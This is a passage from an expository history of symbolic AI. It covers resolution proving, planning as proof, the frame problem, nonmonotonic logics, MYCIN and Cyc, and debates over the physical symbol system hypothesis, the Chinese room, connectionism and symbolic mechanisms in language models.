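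The rule works on *clauses*, lists of alternatives joined by "or". If one clause contains a statement and another contains its negation, the program cancels the pair and joins what is left. For example, "P or Q" and "not-P or R" give "Q or R". If the two statements contain variables, the program first calculates the substitution that makes them match, instead of trying terms at random. To prove a conclusion, the program assumes its negation and looks for a contradiction.

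Here is the litmus inference with its hidden premise written out:

1. x does not turn litmus paper red, or x is an acid. (premise)
2. Vinegar turns litmus paper red. (premise)
3. Vinegar is not an acid. (the opposite of the conclusion)
4. Vinegar does not turn litmus paper red. (from lines 1 and 3, with vinegar in place of x)

Line 4 contradicts line 2. Cancelling them leaves a clause with no alternatives, which cannot be true, so if the premises are true, vinegar is an acid.

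Robinson proved that resolution alone is enough for first-order logic. If a finite set of clauses is contradictory, applying the rule repeatedly will eventually produce the empty clause. If the set is consistent, the program may run forever, because first-order logic has no decision procedure.

Robinson called resolution a machine-oriented rule. Logicians had traditionally kept each step of a proof small enough for a person to grasp in a single act of thought. A rule for a machine only has to produce conclusions that follow from the premises, in steps that an algorithm can check, so those steps can be larger. But Robinson admitted that the simplest way of using resolution is quite inefficient, and he ended his paper with principles for narrowing the search.

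### Proofs as plans

Cordell Green, at the Stanford Research Institute, built QA3, a program close to the Advice Taker. It used first-order logic as its language and a resolution prover for deduction. When asked where an object was, QA3 proved that the object was in some place and kept track of which place the proof used. Green reports in *Theorem-Proving by Resolution as a Basis for Question-Answering Systems* that QA3 compared favourably with several other general question-answering programs.

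Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, extended this to planning by treating an action as a function that turns one state of the world into another. Suppose a robot has these facts about a box:

- In state s₁, the box is at b.
- If the box is at b in state s, it is at c in the state push(b, c, s).
- If the box is at c in state s, it is at d in the state push(c, d, s).

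The question is whether there is a state in which the box is at d. The program assumes there is none and attaches a placeholder for the answer, which it fills in during the proof.

| Line | Where the box is not | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assumption | At d in s | s |
| 2. From line 1 and the third fact | At c in s | push(c, d, s) |
| 3. From line 2 and the second fact | At b in s | push(c, d, push(b, c, s)) |
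| 4. From line 3 and the first fact | Contradiction | push(c, d, push(b, c, s₁)) |

Read from the inside out, the answer is a plan to push the box from b to c and then from c to d. QA3 used the same prover to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, write simple computer programs and plan actions for a real robot.

A proof that a goal is reachable does not always tell a robot what to do. In one of Green's examples, action i leads from the starting point to either b or c, but nobody knows which. Action j leads from b to the goal, and action k leads there from c. The prover correctly concludes that either "i, then j" or "i, then k" will reach the goal, but a robot can't act on that without knowing which. Green added a test of the robot's position, so the answer became "do i, then do j if you are at b, and otherwise do k".

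QA3 is strong evidence that one deduction method can work on very different subjects. But Green reported that people who used his programs had trouble expressing their problems in logic.

### The frame problem

Suppose someone adds a fourth fact about the box's surroundings:

- In state s₁, the lamp is on.

The robot now pushes the box from b to c. The four facts do not imply that the lamp is still on, though any person would assume it is. The fourth fact is about s₁, and the push produces a different state, push(b, c, s₁). A world where pushing the box switches the lamp off is consistent with all four facts.

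To get the conclusion, a programmer has to add another sentence stating that if the lamp is on in state s, it is also on in push(b, c, s). McCarthy and Patrick Hayes called sentences like this *frame axioms*. In 1969 they named the need for so many of them the *frame problem*. With 10 kinds of action and 20 properties that can change, there are 200 combinations, and most of the axioms would only record that an action leaves a property unchanged.

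Some of these axioms would also sometimes be false. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give the example of John, who wakes up and eats breakfast. One could write an axiom that people who are awake stay awake through breakfast, but occasionally someone falls asleep during it.

A programmer would like to say that facts stay true unless something changes them, but a program using ordinary logic would then have to prove that nothing had changed them.

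One obstacle to formalizing common sense is that adding a premise to a valid inference never invalidates it. If C follows from A and B, then C is true in every situation where A and B are true, including those where some further fact D is also true. Logicians call this property *monotonicity*, because the set of conclusions can only grow as premises are added.

In everyday reasoning, though, new information can overturn a conclusion without making its premises false. Hanks and McDermott describe a student who usually meets an advisor on Thursday afternoons and therefore expects a meeting next Thursday. If the student then learns that the advisor will be away all week, the student no longer expects the meeting, although it is still true that they usually meet on Thursdays. The first conclusion was reasonable but not valid. One could make it valid by adding the premise that next Thursday is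 a typical Thursday, just as one can add a premise about acids to the litmus inference. But that premise is itself a reasonable guess, which the student could not have deduced from anything.

### Logics that take conclusions back

Around 1980 several researchers tried to extend logic to handle guesses of this kind. The results are called *nonmonotonic logics*, because adding a fact can invalidate an earlier conclusion.

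Raymond Reiter's version adds *default rules* of the form "if you believe A, and B is consistent with what you believe, then believe C". Two defaults can conflict, as when Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Reiter's rules then allow two coherent sets of beliefs, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he isn't. Hanks and McDermott accept a conclusion only if it belongs to every such set, so they conclude nothing about Nixon's pacifism, which seems right.

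McCarthy's version, *circumscription*, assumes that as few things as possible have a given property. For the frame problem, he chose abnormality. Normal facts stay true after normal events, and nothing is abnormal unless the axioms require it.

Reiter's default rules are precise, but they don't guarantee, as a formal system does, that a machine can check each step. A default step is allowed only if the negation of B *cannot* be derived, and first-order logic has no general method for determining this.

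Hanks and McDermott wanted to know whether these logics at least gave the intended results. They wrote four axioms for a simple story, now known as the Yale shooting problem, in which somebody loads a gun, waits, and shoots a person. Under the axioms, the person is alive at the start; loading a gun makes it loaded; shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them, which is abnormal because being alive would otherwise persist; and all normal facts persist through normal events.

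Obviously the victim should die. But the axioms allow two histories with as little abnormality as possible.

| | Intended history | Unintended history |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | Dead | Alive |
| What is abnormal | The shot ends a life | The wait unloads the gun |

In the second history the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait. Each history contains one abnormality, so circumscription does not favor either, and it implies only that the victim is alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott found the same result with Reiter's defaults and with a third logic that McDermott had helped to invent.

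People prefer the first history because they think forward in time. Yoav Shoham proposed a logic that puts abnormalities as late as possible, and Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that one can specify such a preference. Hanks and McDermott objected that the conclusion now depends entirely on the preference for late abnormalities, which someone has to justify separately for each kind of problem. If several years passed between the wait and the shot, for instance, it would be reasonable to think that the gun was no longer loaded.

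McCarthy (1986), in *Logic in AI*, discusses a similar example from Lifschitz in which the difficulty with form is especially clear. A robot tries to put block A on block B, and then to put B on block C. It can't move a block that has something on top, so if the first action succeeds, the second fails. Again there is an unwanted history, in which the first action fails for no reason and the second succeeds. "If the first succeeds, the second fails" is logically equivalent to "they do not both succeed", which is symmetric in the two actions. The logical content of the axioms therefore doesn't determine which action prevents the other. McCarthy concluded that one must either take into account which side of the arrow a statement is on or use a notation that represents causes explicitly.

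In 1991 Reiter found a neater way to handle simple cases in ordinary logic. His method uses a single sentence for each property, listing everything that can change it. For example, the lamp is on after an action if and only if the action was switching it on, or it was on before and the action was not switching it off. This takes 20 sentences where the old method might need 200, and the sentence for the lamp implies that it stays on when the robot pushes the box. But whoever writes that sentence has to know everything that could turn the lamp off, including power cuts.

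### The argument over logic

Marvin Minsky, who had planned to design the Advice Taker with McCarthy, attacked the whole approach in an appendix to his 1974 essay *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*. He objected to separating facts from general rules of inference. He thought each fact needs advice attached to it about when to use it and when not to. For instance, one can safely chain together two or three facts about what is near what, but not a hundred. Minsky wanted to state such limits directly, and complained that one can't do so in a purely logical system.

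Another of Minsky's examples is the instruction not to cross the road if a car is coming. A pedestrian can't prove that no car is coming, and learning more about blind driveways and speeding drivers makes a proof even harder. PLANNER, a programming language developed at MIT, let a program make a limited attempt to prove that a car *is* coming and cross if the attempt failed. Minsky thought this was closer to what people do.

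Minsky also thought that logicians' concern with consistency had done great harm. Nobody is completely consistent, he argued, and what matters is how one copes with a contradiction. In standard logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so one mistake in a large store of facts could, in principle, justify any conclusion. Minsky noted that people who run into the liar paradox usually laugh and reject the deduction.

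Hayes replied to such critics in a 1977 paper, *In Defence of Logic*, arguing that they had confused logic with one way of using it. A resolution prover that tries everything is a kind of program, and often a bad one. Logic is a theory of what sentences mean and what follows from them, and does not specify how a program should search. On this view, Minsky's complaints about control apply to the provers of the 1960s, not to the idea of storing knowledge in logical sentences.

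Moore (1982) also defended logic, arguing that disappointing experiments with theorem provers in the late 1960s did not show that logic is bound to be inefficient. In his view, programs need logic when their knowledge is incomplete. For example, suppose that a green block sits on a block of unknown colour, which sits on a blue block. If the middle block is green, it is on the blue block, and if it isn't, the green top block is on it. Either way, a green block is directly on top of one that isn't green, but a program that could only store a definite colour for each block could not reach this conclusion.

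These defences succeed against the claim that logic is useless, but they do much less to show that logic is a good account of ordinary thinking. McDermott, who had been one of the leading advocates of logic in AI, gave up the idea that it was. In *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987), he argued that writing down what people know before deciding how a machine should use it makes sense only if a large part of thinking is deduction. Otherwise it hardly matters what follows deductively from the sentences. By then he thought very little thinking was deduction. A mechanic who works back from a noise to a fault, for instance, is not drawing a valid conclusion, since other faults could make the same noise. McDermott saw no way to study what people know without also writing programs that use the knowledge.

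McCarthy had read the essay before publication and called it a recantation. He wrote that McDermott had found real difficulties, but that he himself had never expected the logical approach to be easy and was not discouraged. His optimism rested mainly on nonmonotonic reasoning, which he thought people had barely begun to explore. He added that he would carry on in any case, largely because logic was what he knew how to do. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) largely agreed with McDermott, although the two had developed a nonmonotonic logic together.

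McDermott seems to have had the stronger argument. McCarthy's hope for better logics was reasonable, and researchers did develop some. But if a logic gives the right result only after someone specifies which guesses are sensible, that person is still doing the hard part.

### MYCIN with and without its rules

While these researchers argued about general methods, others built *expert systems*, programs that store a specialist's knowledge of one narrow subject as rules. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. One rule, for bacteria in the blood, is that if the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, there is evidence of strength 0.7 that they belong to the genus *Bacteroides*.

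MYCIN worked backward, much as the Logic Theorist did. To identify an organism, it looked for rules whose conclusions concerned the organism's identity, then tried to establish their conditions from other rules or by asking the physician. When two rules supported the same conclusion, it combined their strengths. Strengths of 0.7 and 0.4 give 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82, since the second rule adds 0.4 of the 0.3 that remains between 0.7 and 1.

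Like the litmus rule, MYCIN's rules are formalised but not topic-neutral. They are also weaker, because the organism may be something else even when all the conditions hold. The inferences are therefore not valid, and the designers did not intend them to be.

MYCIN kept its rules separate from the program that applied them. William van Melle took out the medical knowledge and called what was left EMYCIN, for "essential" or "empty" MYCIN. EMYCIN could not diagnose anything by itself, but other teams added their own rules to it. One version, PUFF, interpreted lung tests, and another, SACON, advised engineers on how to analyse the strength of structures. The same inference engine worked for all of these subjects, as McCarthy had hoped a general routine would.

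*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the rule-based program MYCIN on meningitis, where treatment often has to start before anyone knows the cause. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases from hospital records, including tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case. The treatment the patient had actually received brought the total to ten prescriptions per case.

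Eight outside specialists then judged all 100 prescriptions, presented in random order and in a standard format. The specialists did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if it was equivalent to the judge's own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases where most judges accepted it (out of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable cause |
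|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

"Most judges" here means at least five of the eight, so a case in which they split four to four over MYCIN's prescription counts as one of its three failures. MYCIN's lead over the best specialist is two ratings out of 80, which is far too small to show that it was better, but the result does show that it performed about as well as good specialists on these cases. The hospital's doctors never left a cause untreated either, partly because they prescribed several drugs at once. They did so in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

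Yu and colleagues admit that ten cases is a small sample, but they had to keep it small because each judge assessed 100 prescriptions. People had also examined the patients and written the summaries, so MYCIN started only after somebody had decided what was worth recording. Venn had made a similar point about logical machines.

Yu and colleagues credit the result first to MYCIN's detailed knowledge of meningitis, which they thought was more complete than most physicians'. The rules were also very recent, and for one case the best treatment appeared only in the latest specialist journals. Some of the credit belongs to the engine, which reliably checks for rare diseases. Five of the seven missed infections in the study came from a single case of tuberculous meningitis, where a week of headaches was a subtle clue. But the engine can check for tuberculosis only if someone has given it a rule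 about tuberculosis.

### Cyc

Expert systems tended to fail badly outside their subject. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, liked to describe a program for skin diseases that diagnosed a rusty car with measles. Nothing in its rules distinguished cars from patients. Lenat thought such programs lacked the everyday knowledge that people never bother to write down, such as the fact that people who have died stay dead or that nobody can be in two places at once.

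In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project at a research consortium in Texas to write common-sense knowledge down in logical sentences. Leibniz had lacked the true numbers for his concepts, and Lenat proposed to hire people to supply the equivalent by hand. He expected that once Cyc had enough knowledge, it would be able to learn the rest by reading. In 1986 he estimated that it would need about 250,000 rules.

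According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 essay *Cyc: Obituary for the greatest monument to logical AGI*, Cyc had about 30 million assertions after 40 years, 120 times as many as Lenat had estimated, and had taken about 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars to build. Liu finds no sign that it ever reached the stage of learning mostly by itself. Its owner, Cycorp, survived by selling applications that Liu considers much like those of ordinary expert systems.

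Lenat was more hopeful. Shortly before his death in 2023, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. They argue that Cyc can do things that language models do unreliably, such as carrying out long chains of deduction and giving the actual reasons for a conclusion. Lenat had an obvious interest in judging Cyc favorably, and Cycorp has published few test results that outsiders could check. This secrecy also makes it hard to be sure that Liu is right about everything Cyc can't do. Still, if the project had come close to its original aim, Cycorp would have had good reason to demonstrate it publicly.

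Cyc's designers also had to give up much of the simplicity of McCarthy's plan. They divided the sentences into contexts, called *microtheories*, each of which only has to be consistent within itself. Cyc can therefore contain both "vampires do not exist" and "Dracula is a vampire", as long as the second sentence is in a microtheory about the novel. This partly answers Minsky's complaint about consistency.

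Speed was another problem, because a single general method that was sufficient in theory was too slow in practice at this scale. According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc has more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules, each fast on a particular kind of question, and uses a general theorem prover only as a last resort.

Bar-Hillel had doubted that McCarthy could get from a toy example to real common sense, while McCarthy expected the complexity to be easy to add once the conceptual problems were solved. Cyc's history favours Bar-Hillel and makes it hard to believe that the Advice Taker lacked only a modest stock of facts. A different collection of logical sentences might still be enough, since Lenat's team may have chosen the wrong ones or organised them badly.

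Language models have meanwhile acquired much everyday knowledge from ordinary text, without anyone writing it as axioms. Lenat and Marcus wanted to combine the two approaches by using Cyc to check what language models produce and using the models to draft candidate sentences for Cyc. The models would do some of the writing that Lenat's staff had been doing by hand since 1984.

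## The physical symbol system hypothesis and its critics

By the mid-1970s, AI programs could play chess, plan a robot's movements and recommend antibiotics. They had little in common except that they all stored symbolic expressions and changed them step by step. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the Turing Award lecture by Newell and Simon (1976), proposed that this common feature is what makes intelligence possible, in people as well as machines.

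Newell and Simon compared the physical symbol system hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, from which doctors knew what kind of cause to look for long before anyone knew the details.

### What counts as a symbol

In a physical symbol system, a *symbol* is a physical pattern, and an *expression* is a group of symbols physically arranged in some way, such as side by side. The system also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. Newell and Simon then define two relations.

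- An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it.
- The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process.

Newell and Simon add further conditions to their definition of a physical symbol system. A symbol may designate any expression, expressions last until something changes them, and the system can hold a practically unlimited number of them. General-purpose computers come close to meeting all these conditions.

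Computer memory provides the simplest example of designation. Suppose a program stores the axiom "p implies (q or p)" in six memory cells, with each connective written before the terms it joins. Each cell contains an item and the address of the next cell.

| Address | Item | Next cell |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | implies | 101 |
| 101 | p | 102 |
| 102 | the list at 200 | none |
| 200 | or | 201 |
| 201 | q | 202 |
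| 202 | p | none |

The number 200 in cell 102 designates the expression "q or p". The machine can use that number to find the expression and read it, or replace q with r. The number doesn't resemble the expression, and the program could have stored the expression elsewhere.

An editor's note in a reprint of the lecture warns that designation here concerns only relations inside a computer, whereas philosophers usually mean a relation between a system and its surroundings. The definition seems wider than that, since a robot's symbol for a box designates the box if the robot can use the symbol to find and push it. But Newell and Simon explain the idea using addresses, which refer only to locations inside the machine. MYCIN's symbol for *Bacteroides* is somewhere in between, because the bacteria affect the program's behaviour only through what a physician types in.

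### The hypothesis

Newell and Simon claimed that physical symbol systems have "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They used "sufficient" to mean that people can organise any large enough system of this kind so that it is intelligent. The means are also "necessary" because, they claimed, any intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. They defined general intelligent action as behaviour with the same scope as human behaviour, which suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

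The hypothesis is the constitutive reading of the argument about form and intelligence, but Newell and Simon presented it as an empirical generalisation rather than deriving it from the nature of valid inference. They knew of no way to connect symbols with intelligence on purely logical grounds. They wrote that the hypothesis "could indeed be false" and that only evidence about the natural world could count for or against it.

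Newell and Simon claimed that symbols are "necessary" for intelligence, so a single intelligent system without symbols would refute their hypothesis. This makes it stricter than the germ theory of disease, which, as they noted, is just as important even though many diseases are not caused by germs.

### How meaning came back

Newell and Simon begin their history of the physical symbol system hypothesis with formal logic. They write that the work of Frege, Whitehead and Russell led to a view of logic as a game played with meaningless tokens according to purely syntactic rules, and that "progress was first made by walking away from all that seemed relevant to meaning". This is unfair to Frege, who attacked the comparison with a game at length.

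Turing's machines automated the manipulation of tokens, and their data were strings of zeros and ones that did not refer to anything. Newell and Simon thought this was essential because it reduced computation to a physical process. The universal machine also supplied half of what they called interpretation by showing that a machine can run from a description. They credited the other half to the stored program of the 1940s, which let a machine treat its own data as instructions. The earlier ENIAC had only twenty registers, too few to hold a program.

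Designation arrived in 1956 with *list processing* (see the table above). Colleagues kept asking Newell and Simon where the data were. They expected some list to contain the actual contents, and found it strange that there were only symbols designating other symbol structures. Newell and Simon acknowledge that programmers had used addresses for years, but list processing made addresses the basis of a general way of representing things. In 1959–60, McCarthy's programming language LISP made lists independent of any particular machine and turned them into a formal system as powerful as Turing's.

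Newell and Simon had started with *Principia*, but they give logic a smaller role in this history than one might expect. They say that only Turing's step had a theoretical motive. The stored program came out of experience with ENIAC, and list processing came out of trying to write intelligent programs. In their account, setting meaning aside was only the first stage, and AI began once programmers had put some of it back. The restored meaning was fairly thin, however, because a symbol that leads to another memory cell still doesn't refer to things in the world, as the word "whales" does.

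### The evidence in 1976

As evidence for sufficiency, Newell and Simon cited twenty years of programs, from the Logic Theorist to systems that handled language and visual scenes. They acknowledged that few of these programs performed at an expert level. The best-known exceptions were Samuel's checkers program and DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from chemical data. Chess programs played like competent amateurs, and programs that had to see or hear performed far worse than people.

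The evidence for necessity came from psychology. Researchers asked people to think aloud while solving problems, then wrote programs that went through similar steps. Many of the methods in the General Problem Solver, a successor to the Logic Theorist, came from transcripts of these sessions. The program compared the current expression with the goal and chose an operation that would reduce the difference. Newell and Simon illustrate this with the equation AX + B = CX + D, where the goal has the form "X = something". One subtracts CX to remove it from the right side, subtracts B to remove it from the left, and then divides by A − C.

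People often solve equations this way, but an equation already consists of symbols, so the example is little evidence of how anyone recognises a face or catches a ball.

Newell and Simon also cited the lack of rival explanations as evidence for their hypothesis. Behaviourism and Gestalt theory, the main alternatives in psychology, had not shown that their mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. That was a reasonable point in 1976, but it no longer holds, because neural networks have since become a working rival.

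### How rules that ignore meaning can respect it

If a machine responds only to the form of its symbols, it may seem mysterious that the results make sense. In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland (1981) starts with the solitaire game in which pegs jump over one another on a board. Only the positions of the pegs affect which moves are legal. Their colour and events outside the game make no difference. One could play the same game with marbles or, on a big enough board, with helicopters.

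The tokens of a formal system can also have meanings, but the rules do not depend on them. If the starting formulas are true and the system is sound, a machine that follows the rules will produce only true formulas. For such a system, Haugeland's remark that the semantics will take care of itself is a description of soundness.

The meanings of the symbols aren't arbitrary. Haugeland imagines a machine that prints strings such as "84−1×5=", which look like gibberish. But suppose "4" means minus, "−" means four, "1" means equals, "×" means three, "5" means plus and "=" means one. The string then reads 8 − 4 = 3 + 1, and the machine's other strings also become true equations. There are over a trillion ways to assign the fifteen meanings to the fifteen signs, and most of them produce nonsense. Finding one that makes all the output true is therefore a discovery about how the system relates to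 numbers.

Outside mathematics, truth alone does not make a reply sensible. If someone asks for the capital of Illinois, "2 + 7 = 9" is true but useless, and even "Chicago", which is false, makes more sense. Haugeland could not say what rules for conversation should preserve instead of truth, though he suggested "nonasininity", with a question mark. Soundness explains how a machine can prove theorems but not how it can choose something worth saying.

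Fodor applied the same idea to the mind. In *Methodological Solipsism*, a 1980 paper reprinted in Haugeland's *Mind Design* (1981), he proposed a *formality condition*, under which mental processes have access only to the formal properties of mental representations. By "formal" he meant properties one can specify without mentioning truth, reference or meaning. He admitted that this notion was "intuitive and metaphoric".

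The condition is attractive because it explains how a physical process can be rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of a thinker who infers "Moby Dick is a mammal" from "whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale". If these thoughts are sentences in an inner language, a mechanism that reacts only to the arrangement of their words can make the inference, and soundness ensures that the conclusion is true if the premises are.

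Fodor also accepted some odd consequences. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU rearranged blocks on request and answered questions about them, but the blocks did not exist. Winograd had only set up the program's memory as if they did. All the program's beliefs were false, which made no difference to how it worked. Fodor described it as a computer that "dreams that it's a robot". He concluded that a psychology of this kind could study belief but not knowledge, because nobody can know something false.

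Critics replied that Fodor had left meaning no role in explaining behavior. If someone sets out for the grocery store and not the post office, it seems important that the intention was about the grocery store. *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways* (Devitt, 1991) discusses this puzzle, which Stephen Stich raised. Fodor answered that the laws of psychology refer to what thoughts are about, while the underlying mechanisms respond only to form. Other philosophers reject the formality condition and think that the meaning of an inner sign for "and" helps explain what a mind does with it. Both sides agree that there is no little person in the head reading the signs.

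### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that no program could produce understanding by itself. His example was a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served a burned one, and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could give the sensible answer, no, although the story doesn't mention whether he did.

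Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which Chinese signs to hand out in response to which others, and he identifies them all by shape. He doesn't know that the batches are background information, a story and some questions, or that the signs he hands out are answers. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but Searle still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that a computer running the same program doesn't either. In a later version for Scientific American (1990), his first premise was that programs are purely formal.

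The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head. The system would then be part of him, so if he does not understand Chinese, it can't either.

That last step is not valid. The wheels of a car are round even though the car is not. Searle needs the further premise that nothing inside a person can understand something the person does not. This is plausible for ordinary people, but defenders of the systems reply would deny it for an imaginary man who has memorised an entire program for conversing in Chinese.

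In another reply, the program controls a robot with a camera and arms. By Newell and Simon's definition, its symbol for a hamburger could then designate hamburgers, unlike the signs in the sealed room. Searle responded that the man in the room would just receive more signs, some from the camera, and would not know that his own signs were moving the arms. That is true of the man, but whether it is also true of the robot depends on whether the systems reply is right.

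Searle names Newell and Simon as a target because they had written in 1963 that computers have the same kind of cognition as people. His Chinese room argument counts against that claim, but much less against their 1976 hypothesis, which is about intelligent *action*, because he grants that the room's answers are perfect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes Searle's narrow conclusion, that running a program does not produce real understanding, from the broader one that human minds are not computational systems at all. The broader conclusion has weaker support. Searle himself wrote that he had not disproved the claim that understanding English is just more symbol manipulation, although he thought it looked incredible.

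### Dreyfus on skill and context

Searle allowed that the program might behave perfectly, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that it would. Haugeland compared Searle's objection to saying that a drink made from coal tar would not be wine whatever it tasted like, and Dreyfus's to saying that nobody can make coal tar taste like wine. Haugeland thought Dreyfus's kind of objection more likely to succeed.

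In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus attacked the assumption that the mind works on bits of information according to formal rules. He argued that although beginners may follow rules, experts see what to do. He and his brother Stuart later had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. Even with the sums occupying his ability to calculate, Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

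The experiment is good evidence against deliberate step-by-step reasoning in fast chess, but Newell and Simon had not claimed that masters play that way. They reported in their lecture that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, and that a master may rely on about 50,000 stored patterns, each linked to suitable moves. Recognising a pattern can be fast and effortless and still involve processing symbols. Newell and Simon did misjudge machine chess. They thought brute-force search was a poor prospect, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion with an enormous search.

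Dreyfus's argument about context is harder to answer. He wrote that knowing what a chair is requires knowing about tables, floors, tiredness and how bodies bend. People mostly have this knowledge through living with chairs, not as a list of facts. A rule for using the facts would apply only in some situations, so one would need another rule to recognise those situations, and so on.

A programmer can stop that regress, because a machine's most basic rules operate without any further rule about when to apply them. Daniel Dennett gave the example of a programmer who said that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was a useful prediction, but the program contained no expression with that meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor replied that a symbolic mind must represent what it thinks about but need not represent the rules it follows.

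Dreyfus gave a reason to expect that writing down all context in symbols would take an extremely long time, though he did not prove it impossible. Cyc's forty years fit that expectation. The success of language models, which learned from examples, supports his criticism of hand-written rules but counts against any general claim about what computers can't do.

### Smith's objection to "formal"

Searle, Fodor and Haugeland all assumed that computers are formal, but Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, denied it. He thought this view treats symbols as separate from the things they represent, with no interaction between the two while the program runs. Logic books encourage this view because their examples are about numbers or Socrates, which no proof can affect.

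Real computers are often in contact with what their symbols are about. An email program that displays "3 unread messages" counts messages stored in the same machine, and the number changes when it deletes one, so its processing depends on the things its symbols refer to. Newell and Simon's list addresses are another example, since designation in their sense is a kind of access.

A defender can correctly reply that every step still depends only on the physical state of the memory, which means that the program is formalised in Gödel's sense. But Smith's claim is that computers are not generally cut off from their subject matter, and he seems to be right. Fodor's dreaming computer is a special case. SHRDLU had no access to any blocks because there weren't any, whereas an email program has access to its messages.

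### Do neural networks need symbols?

In the 1980s, researchers known as connectionists revived *neural networks*, in which many simple units pass activity to one another along connections. Training adjusts the strength of each connection. A network has no separate processor and no memory cells that hold symbols, so an intelligent one would seem to be a counterexample to Newell and Simon's hypothesis.

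Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1988 that thought is *systematic*. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and anyone who can infer P from "P and Q" can infer R from "R and S". An inner language explains both facts, because the two thoughts about John and Mary use the same words in a different order, and one mechanical operation extracts the first half of any "and" sentence.

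Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks can be systematic. They objected that one could just as easily build a network that represents "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". They concluded that connectionism doesn't explain why all the minds we find are systematic, unless the network operates on symbols, in which case it only *implements* a symbol system, much as transistors do.

Some connectionists answered that a network can represent structure without containing separate symbols. Paul Smolensky's method does this with tensor products. For example, John might be (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), the role of lover (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). The method multiplies each of a person's numbers by each number of that person's role, then adds the results for the two people.

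| | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
|---|---|---|
| Lover | John: 1, 1, 2, 2 | Mary: 3, 3, 1, 1 |
| Loved one | Mary: 3, −3, 1, −1 | John: 1, −1, 2, −2 |
| Sum | 4, −2, 3, 1 | 4, 2, 3, −1 |

A network can recover John from the first sum, even though none of its four numbers stands for him. It multiplies each pair by the lover's numbers, adds the products, and halves each total. This gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which are John's numbers. Using the loved one's numbers instead gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which are Mary's. Leibniz had a similar idea when he multiplied the numbers of simple concepts and recovered them by division.

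Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that in a true symbol system, the parts of an expression are present whenever the whole is. In a sum like Smolensky's, the parts can only be recovered from the whole, and Fodor and McLaughlin doubted that mechanical rules could respond to such parts. David Chalmers and others argued that a network can work on these representations directly, without taking them apart. Murat Aydede thinks such a network may still count as broadly classical, and that placing symbols side by side is just one way to build a structure.

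If Aydede is right, much of the dispute is about what to call a symbol. The rest is about whether systematicity has to be built in. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained an ordinary neural network on a long series of small invented languages, each with its own rules for combining words. It learned to combine new words about as systematically as people did. This weakens the claim that only an architecture with built-in symbols can explain systematicity, since the right experience may be enough.

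### Symbols inside language models

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. Nobody builds variables or inference rules into them, but in 2025 researchers reported that some models develop something similar.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues, examines how the open model Llama 3 continues patterns. A prompt might contain triples of unrelated words in which the first and third are the same, followed by an incomplete triple. The paper identifies three kinds of *attention heads*, the components that move information between places in the text. Heads in the early layers replace words with variables, based on which words match. Heads in the middle layers predict the next variable. Heads in the later layers look up the word that this variable stands for in the current triple. Copying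 the activity of these heads from one prompt to another changed the model's predictions as this account implies.

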